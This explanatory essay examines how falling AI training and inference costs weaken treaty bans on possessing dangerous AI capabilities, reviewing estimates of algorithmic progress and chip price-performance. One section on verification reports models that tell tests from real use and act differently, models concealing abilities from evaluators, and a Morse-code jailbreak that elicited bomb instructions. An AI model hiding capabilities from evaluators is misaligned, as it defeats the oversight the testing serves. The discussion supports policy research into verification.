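# How the falling cost of training AI weakens bans on possessing a capability

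## Possession bans and the cost of reproducing a capability

A possession ban forbids anyone to develop or hold a certain thing, whatever they intend to do with it. For artificial intelligence, it would cover any system with a specified dangerous ability, such as designing a new pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer networks. A ban on use is narrower, since it lets people own the thing and forbids only using it. A possession ban on an AI capability weakens over time because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. A system that only a few rich companies could afford to train when governments agreed on the ban may later be affordable for a university department, and eventually for a private person.

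The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, which left states free to make and store them. The 189 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. The convention covers biological agents only in types and quantities that peaceful work cannot justify, since a vaccine laboratory needs some of the same organisms as a weapons programme. The drafters of an AI ban would face the same overlap, because a model that finds security holes for a software company can also find them for a thief.

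The practical argument for banning possession anyway is that the use of an AI system is hard to observe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is based partly on the judgement that inspectors can detect the creation of a new AI much more easily than dangerous work by an existing one.

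### What there is to possess

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. To train a model, a computer runs data through it, measures how far the output is from what the developer wanted, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question someone has typed.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 320 years at its rated speed. Some worrying capabilities take far less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency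 and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. It took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which the same chip could do in 28 hours. They think biological tools of this sort could play a part in weapons development. If a ban had covered these tools, the cost of training them would have done little to reinforce it, even at the start.

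The ban, though, is defined by a capability rather than a number of operations. Pilz et al. distinguish performance, a quantitative measure such as a model's error rate at predicting the next word, from capabilities, which are what the model can do in the world, such as solve coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but capabilities can appear abruptly and are hard to predict.

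To compare costs across years, one needs a fixed capability: a level of ability that stays the same while the date changes. Researchers usually define it by a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. Single benchmarks wear out, because after a while every new model scores near 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

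expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so that a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of about 145 and a slope of 0.21, which means that a model at 140 should solve a quarter of it and a model at 150 nearly three quarters.

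An index like this lets an economist compare the cost of reaching a score of 130 in different years. It would work less well as the basis for a law. Most people do near-perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern, so one number cannot rank people and models correctly on both. A government that wants to ban AI help with pathogens cares about one narrow ability, which a model with a middling overall score might have.

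### Why a capability is harder to inspect than a warhead

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts the case and finds no comparable instrument for AI. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical trace in a data centre that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

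They could test the model itself, but a test is much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Testers may not ask in the right way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that reliably supplied bomb-making instructions when users put the request in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that tests of behaviour set a lower bound on a capability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly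 like one that lacks the ability. A more discerning examiner can reduce how much a model is able to conceal, but the same examiner cannot do so by pressing the model harder.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out another problem with possession bans. Nobody can test a system for a dangerous capability until someone has built it, so by the time a test finds the capability, someone already possesses it. The paper also calls AI development fundamentally unverifiable, which seems too strong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check on restricted AI research, including whistleblower schemes, short-notice inspections and reviews of training code. But Scher agrees that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical footprint.

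In practice, a ban on a capability tends to become a limit on training compute, which is measurable and serves as a proxy for the capability. This works as long as the capability needs a great deal of compute. Scher considers a cluster equivalent to about eight H100s effectively undetectable, meaning no known method could reliably find all such clusters in the world. A ban enforced through chips therefore weakens as the compute needed to reproduce the capability falls.

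### Copying a model and training one

Someone who wants a banned capability can copy a model that has it or train a new one, and the costs of copying and training are almost unrelated.

Copying a trained model costs about as much as copying any other large file. It becomes possible when a developer publishes the weights, as with open-weight models, or when someone steals or leaks them. The holder then pays only for inference, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running models at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Nobody can recall the copies, so a single release can undo a ban within hours, even if the training run cost a billion dollars.

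Training a new model is slower than using leaked weights, but it doesn't require a leak. Better security can in principle keep weights from spreading, but even if every developer with the capability guards its weights perfectly, the price of a new training run still falls for everyone else. The price also falls if no developer has built the capability because all of them obey the ban.

### How the training cost falls

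A simple model captures the decline:

cost in year t = F × p / (a × h)^t

F is the training compute required when someone first achieves the capability, and p is the price of one operation at that time. The compute efficiency gain, a, is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the required compute each year, and h is the factor by which chip performance per dollar grows each year. After t years, the run needs F/a^t operations and each operation costs p/h^t. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

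Suppose a capability first costs $100 million in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts h at 1.49 since 2023. If a is 3, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, to $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and $1.1 million after three. The timetable depends heavily on a.

| Compute efficiency gain, a | Yearly fall in cost, a × 1.49 | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
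|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only chips improve) | 1.5-fold | 5.8 | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 3.0-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 15-fold | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 30-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Researchers disagree widely about the value of a, and the table shows that this disagreement matters for policy. Depending on a, a rule might keep a capability out of reach of a $10,000 budget for eight years or for less than three.

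Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for chips of the 2020 to 2023 generations, which include the H100. At that rate, $100 million pays for about 7,100 chips running day and night for a year, which takes a data centre that inspectors could hope to find. $10,000 rents eight chips for about a month, a cluster of the size Scher regards as effectively undetectable.

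Turned around, the formula gives the waiting time for an actor with a budget B:

t = ln(F × p / B) / ln(a × h)

A much higher initial cost adds little time before a dangerous capability becomes affordable, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of that cost. At a = 3, a capability that first costs $1 billion reaches any given budget only a year and a half later than one that first costs $100 million.

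The formula also prices only the computing for one successful run, ignoring salaries, data and failed experiments. It assumes that a and h hold steady, and that a is the same for small and huge runs. Money for chips does not guarantee a good model, since training at large scale is difficult engineering, as Pilz and his co-authors acknowledge.

### The part that comes from chips

The rate h is better measured than a. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty about chips is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithms. At a = 3, the cost would take 3.3 years to fall to $1 million at the low end of that interval and 2.9 years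 at the high end.

The trend is uneven, however. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The pace has been slower over a longer period. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which would make h about 1.32. The price of a single chip is a poor guide to this trend. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at its release in 2022 as the P100 had in 2016, but did seventeen times as much computing per dollar.

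Epoch's figure of 1.49 is also based on purchase prices and on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications. Someone who rents pays the market rate, which can rise for some time. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rents for the H100, a chip by then more than three years old, had risen by 40%. The shortage seemed to be easing by late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A would-be violator who has to rent in a year when rates rise could find the forbidden capability no cheaper than the year before, unless the algorithms had improved. Such swings probably matter little over five years, but they can matter a lot over one or two, which is the whole span at the bottom of the table.

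### More actors at each level, and a higher level for each actor

The most careful study of how falling costs affect the spread of AI is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the Pilz paper. It begins with image recognition. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

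That history is a fair check on the cost formula. The cost fell by a factor of at least 200 in four years, or about 3.8 a year. Pilz and his co-authors report that chips doubled in performance per dollar roughly every two years in that era, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Together those rates predict that the cost would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the actual rate. Their figures for language models are rougher. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

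Their model writes performance as a function of money, in two steps. Spending buys operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

Both functions improve with time. Their term for the combination of a and h is compute efficiency. As it improves, the whole curve of performance against spending shifts, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less spending, so more actors can reach it over time. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of spending buys more performance, so every actor, including the richest, reaches a higher level than before. The cost formula quantifies the access effect.

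To show how the two work together, Pilz and his co-authors imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes some level of performance, and three kinds of developer. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, can pay for serious training runs but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are academics, hobbyists and small collectives. The large investors get X first, then the secondary actors, and eventually the compute-limited actors. In the earlier example, with a = 3 and budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $10,000, the secondary actors get X after a year and a half and the compute-limited actors after about six years. By the time the secondary actors have X, the leader's same $100 million goes ten times as far and may have bought a more dangerous Capability Y, though that lead may not protect anyone.

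In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the critical period as the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many poorer groups. They expect this period to be short and the capability to spread even if the leaders restrict access to their own models.

Pilz and his co-authors acknowledge that the scheme depends on simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements at the same time, and each actor has only the models it trains itself. None of these is quite true. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and leading developers keep some of their methods secret. Rising spending by the leaders widens their advantage but doesn't delay others in reaching X. Secrecy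 about methods does delay them, while published weights let them reach X sooner, often by years.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s. After that, even the richest laboratory could gain almost nothing by spending more, and everyone else caught up. If the leading developers obey a possession ban, it imposes a similar ceiling on them by law. They stay below Capability X, while the access effect continues to bring it within reach of everyone else, including those who never meant to obey.

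## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen

How soon Capability X becomes attainable depends mostly on a, the yearly compute efficiency gain. Published ranges for language models differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 a year, based on one 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. The ranges differ partly because data are limited and partly because researchers use the same name for different measurements.

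### Catching up and going first

Suppose the first model to reach some score takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a year later another developer reaches the same score with 10²⁴. The least compute anyone has used to reach that score has fallen tenfold. This yearly fall is called catch-up progress, and anyone can calculate it from the models' release dates, scores and compute figures.

Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms and data to reaching capabilities that no model yet has. It is harder to measure because finding out how much of a new model's ability comes from better methods would require training an equally large model with the old methods, and hardly anyone will spend $100 million on that. Researchers instead train small models with both old and new methods and extrapolate.

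Catch-up progress may well be the faster of the two, because the second developer knows the capability is achievable, may have read how to achieve it, and can often train on the first model's outputs. The first developer may also have used more compute than it needed, and the second can then save some just by being careful.

Catch-up is the relevant rate for a possession ban, because the ban covers a capability and the concern is how little compute someone else would need to reproduce it. But if every developer obeys the ban from the start, a violator has no existing model with that capability to imitate and must do the frontier work alone. Rates measured on ordinary models, whose developers had many predecessors to learn from, would then probably overstate how fast the compute needed for the banned capability falls.

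### The cheapest model so far

The more intuitive way to measure the fall is to pick a score, list the models that reach it, and keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. When the logarithm of their compute is plotted against date, the slope of a straight line through the points gives the yearly rate of decline.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network from 2012. By 2019, that compute had fallen by a factor of 44. It halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

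The result depends on how wasteful the first model was. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The result also depends on the target score. An early model can reach an easy score with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But a hard score may be out of its reach even with vastly more compute, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates could vary by around a factor of ten depending on this choice. This may partly explain why Pilz and his co-authors give a halving time of nine months for image classification, while Hernandez and Brown found sixteen.

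### A formula fitted to many models

The other approach fits a formula to a whole dataset of models, including the ones that set no record. Anson Ho and colleagues did this for language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word:

loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

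N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the number of years since a reference date. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The two exponential terms lower the loss reached with the same parameters and data each year.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the fitted values also give a rate for compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The interval for the yearly factor is 1.8 to 6.3, which is presumably the source of the 2 to 6 range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

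The figure of 3 covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages that make it a useful assistant. The data also end before reasoning models arrived, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks reasoning models, at least on some benchmarks, as an advance as big as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

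Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark results instead of loss. The paper set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With a capability C for each model, they assumed

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods.

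Estimating k requires families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. The paper then calculates b for every model and finds that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. Its main estimate is therefore that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

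The estimate depends heavily on k, which is uncertain. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement over time, and the rest counts as better methods. Using the value of k from LLaMA 2 alone, the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 each year. Using the value from LLaMA 3.1 alone, it falls by a factor of 20. Once Ho and colleagues allowed for statistical error, the range ran from 1, which means no progress, to 50. They distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

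Other versions of the calculation gave widely different estimates of k. Estimating it from all models at once, regardless of recipe, gave about 3. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave 20, with an interval of 7 to 40. Drawing lines through the record-holders in ten overlapping bands of capability gave results from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The paper puts this last method in an appendix and describes it as unreliable.

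### Scher's estimate

Aaron Scher prefers the line method, which Ho and colleagues put in an appendix, because it is easier to understand and draws on more models than the twelve they used to estimate k. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the method to models from 2023 to 2025. The compute figures came from Epoch AI, and the capability scores came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time.

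In the main dataset, 22 models had reached a score of 40, the first on 20 January 2025. Six of them in turn held the record for reaching it with the least compute, and the last of these came out on 10 September 2025. The line through the six records falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, which is a factor of 16.5. That annual figure assumes the pace would hold for a full year, but the records span less than eight months, during which the line falls only about sixfold.

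Scher did the same at intervals of five points, with very uneven results. A score of 20 has the most record-holders, eight models released between March 2023 (GPT-4) and July 2025, and there the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year. The estimated annual fall is 210-fold at a score of 25, an implausible 30,000-fold at 45, and 2-fold at 50, where the estimate is based on two models released five weeks apart.

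The median across all levels is 16. Scher's weighted average, which gives more weight to the levels with better data, is 57, and this is the "60×" of the title. Without the level at 45, that average would be about 25. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes account of earlier studies, is 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Six times the product of those numbers, plus 10% for post-training, gives a training compute of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. Its training took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much, but it beat the older model on the tests.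 At 57-fold a year, an elevenfold fall should take 7.1 months, close to the actual gap between the two releases.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, which Scher chose. The newer model also outperformed the older one with its reasoning switched on, which makes each answer longer. But the base versions of the two models, which have only been pre-trained, are about equally capable, so the elevenfold reduction in compute doesn't seem to depend on the reasoning.

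### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index in Scher's data. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. A critic who thought Scher's rates were too high forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the same target, which would still be a thirteenfold fall in a year.

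The forecast's deadline has passed, and nobody seems to have published a verdict. One obstacle is that the scale has changed. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, the index that Scher used ended in December 2025, and several revisions followed before the deadline. The first dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. Scores fell sharply; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just under 50 in Scher's data but 35 when Artificial Analysis looked back in April 2026. On a literal reading, the forecast would have been failing in August 2026, when the best model in the world scored 63 on the version that Artificial Analysis had just launched, but that score has nothing to do with how much compute a model of DeepSeek's standard needs.

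Scher's starting score for V3.2-Exp may also be wrong. Design for Online, a directory of models, lists V3.2-Exp at 32.9, apparently on the first revised scale. That puts it below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas Scher's data put it 16 points above. The score of 65.9 in Scher's data probably belongs to the finished DeepSeek V3.2, which Artificial Analysis says was released on 1 December 2025. If so, the target was somewhat harder than Scher intended.

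A fairer question is whether any developer has matched V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its compute. Many developers have matched the model, but there are no reliable compute figures for the small models that might have done so with the least compute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* ranks the model 100th of 242 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, down from 10th of 142 at its release.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. That is far above V3.2-Exp's 32.9, which came from a more lenient version of the index. But if the model uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough to train it on only about 1.2 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of what Qwen2.5-72B was trained on. Training it on the same 18 trillion tokens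 would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the top of Scher's interval.

The other is North Mini Code, a programming model from the Canadian company Cohere, which uses 3 billion parameters per token. At that size, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on more than 10 trillion tokens. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported the model's score as 27.6, five points below V3.2-Exp. A model between these two in size could plausibly have matched V3.2-Exp's score with several times less compute than DeepSeek used. A twentyfold fall in compute is possible but unproven.

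### How well the estimates stand up

Outliers can badly distort the line method's estimates. The first model to score 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, a gap that a week of research progress clearly can't explain. Ho and colleagues give a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolating that one-month drop to a full year gives a fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

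In response, Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which also used a lot of compute. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Scher also recalculated the rate at every level, leaving out one record-holding model at a time. At a score of 30, the rate stayed between 14 and 26 a year, but at a score of 40 it ranged from 8.5 to about 17,000 depending on which model was left out. The median therefore seems fairly robust, but the rate at any single level is not. This is a problem for a ban, which applies to one level of one ability.

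Even if the arithmetic is right, how fast the required compute falls depends on how efficiently the first model was trained. If a developer first reached a capability by brute force, the compute needed for it will fall very quickly in the first year and more slowly afterwards. F in the cost formula should therefore be the compute that a competent developer would have needed at the time, because the first run may have used several times more.

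The compute figures are also uncertain. Few leading companies publish them, so Epoch AI estimates many from model size, data and hardware. Errors do not cancel out in the line method because it picks the lowest figure at each moment. An estimate that is ten times too low sets a false record, while one that is ten times too high usually has no effect. In an early version of Scher's analysis, wrong entries for a couple of small models raised the rate to 200 a year. Using only the figures in which Epoch AI has most confidence gives a median of 13 and a weighted average of 47, so the remaining errors probably do not explain the result. Missing figures can also bias it. OpenAI's o1 was as capable as Grok 3 and came out earlier, probably with less compute, but it has no good compute estimate. Including it would have made the line flatter.

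Developers also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. If newer models have had more of this training, a small new model can match a large old one on the test and still be worse at other tasks. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private test questions in September 2026, explicitly to prevent gaming. Even without gaming, an index built around current uses favours recent models, since hardly anyone in 2023 trained a model to operate software tools. These two effects probably inflate all the estimates based on benchmarks. This could matter greatly for a ban on, say, the ability to help with pathogens, because a developer who improves scores in mathematics and programming may not have reduced the compute needed for the dangerous ability.

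Post-training can bias these estimates in either direction. *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out the gains from post-training, so its rate of 3 probably understates what the same compute can do today. Scher's rates include those gains, but the compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for post-training. Scher thinks this was under a tenth of the pre-training compute for the great majority of the models and can safely be ignored. That assumption was reasonable for 2023 and 2024, but it gets weaker as developers move more of their compute into post-training, as xAI had already done with Grok 4. A method that counts only pre-training would count that shift as a reduction in compute.

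*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the most serious objection to the statistical approach. The formula in the 2024 paper assumes that algorithm quality depends only on the date, so every developer in a given year is equally good. In reality some are better, and their skill affects how much compute and data they choose to use. If the better developers also train on more data, the formula attributes gains from their skill to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if their skill lets them use less data.

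One comparison suggests that the second error is the real one. In the formula, the yearly rate of progress in using data is β_year divided by β. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper estimated 0.04. Dividing by a number about nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. These are exponential rates, so if the whole rate for compute were nine times slower, the compute needed would fall by about 11% a year rather than by a factor of three.

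Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and acknowledges that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. In a simulation that used the paper's real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the formula gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. So the bias could be large, but its direction is uncertain.

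The objection matters less for catch-up progress. A line through record-holders shows how much compute somebody used to reach the score, and that is the worrying fact for a ban, however much of the result was due to skill. But the record-holder is likely to be among the most skilled developers in the world, and a less skilled violator would need more compute.

### Which rate to use

Anson Ho, the lead author of both statistical papers, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho calls Whitfill's argument potentially devastating and the evidence as a whole shoddy, but still believes that the compute requirement falls by a factor of several each year. Quite different methods support this, as do simple comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) used the same training compute, but the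 newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That implies that the requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. With post-training included, Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

A cluster of eight H100s, which Scher considers effectively undetectable, would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year at its rated speed, which real training runs never reach. If a capability first takes 10²⁵ FLOP, that requirement has to fall at least fortyfold before a year on the cluster is enough.

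| Estimate | Based on | Yearly fall | Range | Years to fall fortyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given | 7.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 38 benchmarks, k from three model families | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Record-holders in ten bands | 10 | 2 to 400 | 1.6 |
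| Scher, median | Record-holders, 2023–2025 | 16 | – | 1.3 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57 | – | 0.9 |
| Scher, overall view | All evidence to December 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.2 |
| Ho's review | All evidence to February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.6 |

Scher's and Ho's overall views are closer than their headline numbers suggest, and each one's best guess falls well inside the other's interval. A factor of about 10 a year seems the best working figure for catch-up progress in general ability. A factor of 3 is hard to reconcile with progress since 2023, except as a measure of pre-training alone, and the estimate of 60 relies too heavily on one erratic line.

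Underestimating the rate is worse for a regulator than overestimating it. If the regulator plans for compute needs to fall by a factor of 3 a year and they fall by a factor of 20, it has about fifteen months instead of the more than three years it planned for. The opposite mistake leads it to impose strict limits earlier than necessary, which burdens legitimate developers but leaves the ban intact. All of these rates also depend on the assumption, which may well be false, that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones.

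### The cost of running the model

A violator has to run the model as well as train it, and the cost of running it follows a separate trend. Gundlach and colleagues measured this cost as the price of completing a whole benchmark. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it read and wrote during the test by the lowest price on the market. Using data from April 2024 to late 2025, they then estimated how fast the price falls for models with the same score, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

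On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, but this estimate is based on only 13 data points and its interval includes no fall.

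Part of this decline comes from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their profit margins when competitors appear, rather than from technical progress. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can rent chips and offer such a model to customers, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. These prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining decline, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms.

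Prices per token have fallen much faster. Scher calculated that the price for a given index score fell by a median factor of 37 a year, with a weighted average of 82. The difference arises because newer models write many more tokens for each question. A reasoning model may write pages of intermediate steps, including failed attempts, before it gives a one-line answer. Developers have found that a model that does this can match a much larger one that answers at once, so they can use less compute for training in exchange for more compute each time the model is used.

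Of Scher's two Qwen models, the newer one took an eleventh of the training compute but cost eleven times as much to run on the Artificial Analysis index. Qwen2.5-72B writes about 8.5 million tokens to complete the index, for about $3.40, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, with its reasoning on, writes about 60 million, for about $38. The newer model may not even need more arithmetic operations to complete the index, because it uses so few parameters for each token.

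An elevenfold rise in running costs matters to a company with a hundred million users, but usually not to someone who wants a banned capability for a single purpose. Scher cites a study in which a language model produced working attacks on software at about $24 per success. Almost any criminal could afford that, even with a model that needed ten times as many tokens. Running costs may matter more for longer tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark has stayed level or risen as developers push for higher scores, and for some models SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars. But the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. In June 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro, one of the two best open-weight models at the time, completed the index's tasks for an average of four cents each, according to Artificial Analysis, against $3.25 for the leading model,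 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

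## Why the gains differ between large and small training runs

The cost formula uses the same a for every training run, so a new method that saves a student two-thirds of the compute should save Google two-thirds as well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. Most innovations saved roughly the same share of compute regardless of the run's size, but the two that mattered most saved a larger share in larger runs. The figures here come from the paper's November 2026 version.

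### Taking a modern model apart

The 2024 paper that estimated the rate of improvement at a factor of about 3 a year implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If many separate inventions produced that gain, researchers should be able to remove them from a modern model one at a time, in experiments called ablations, and see the gain disappear.

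Gundlach and colleagues used a tiny Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters (the largest GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion). They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The biggest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from applying normalisation before each block of the network, as newer models do, instead of after. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, reduced compute by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17.

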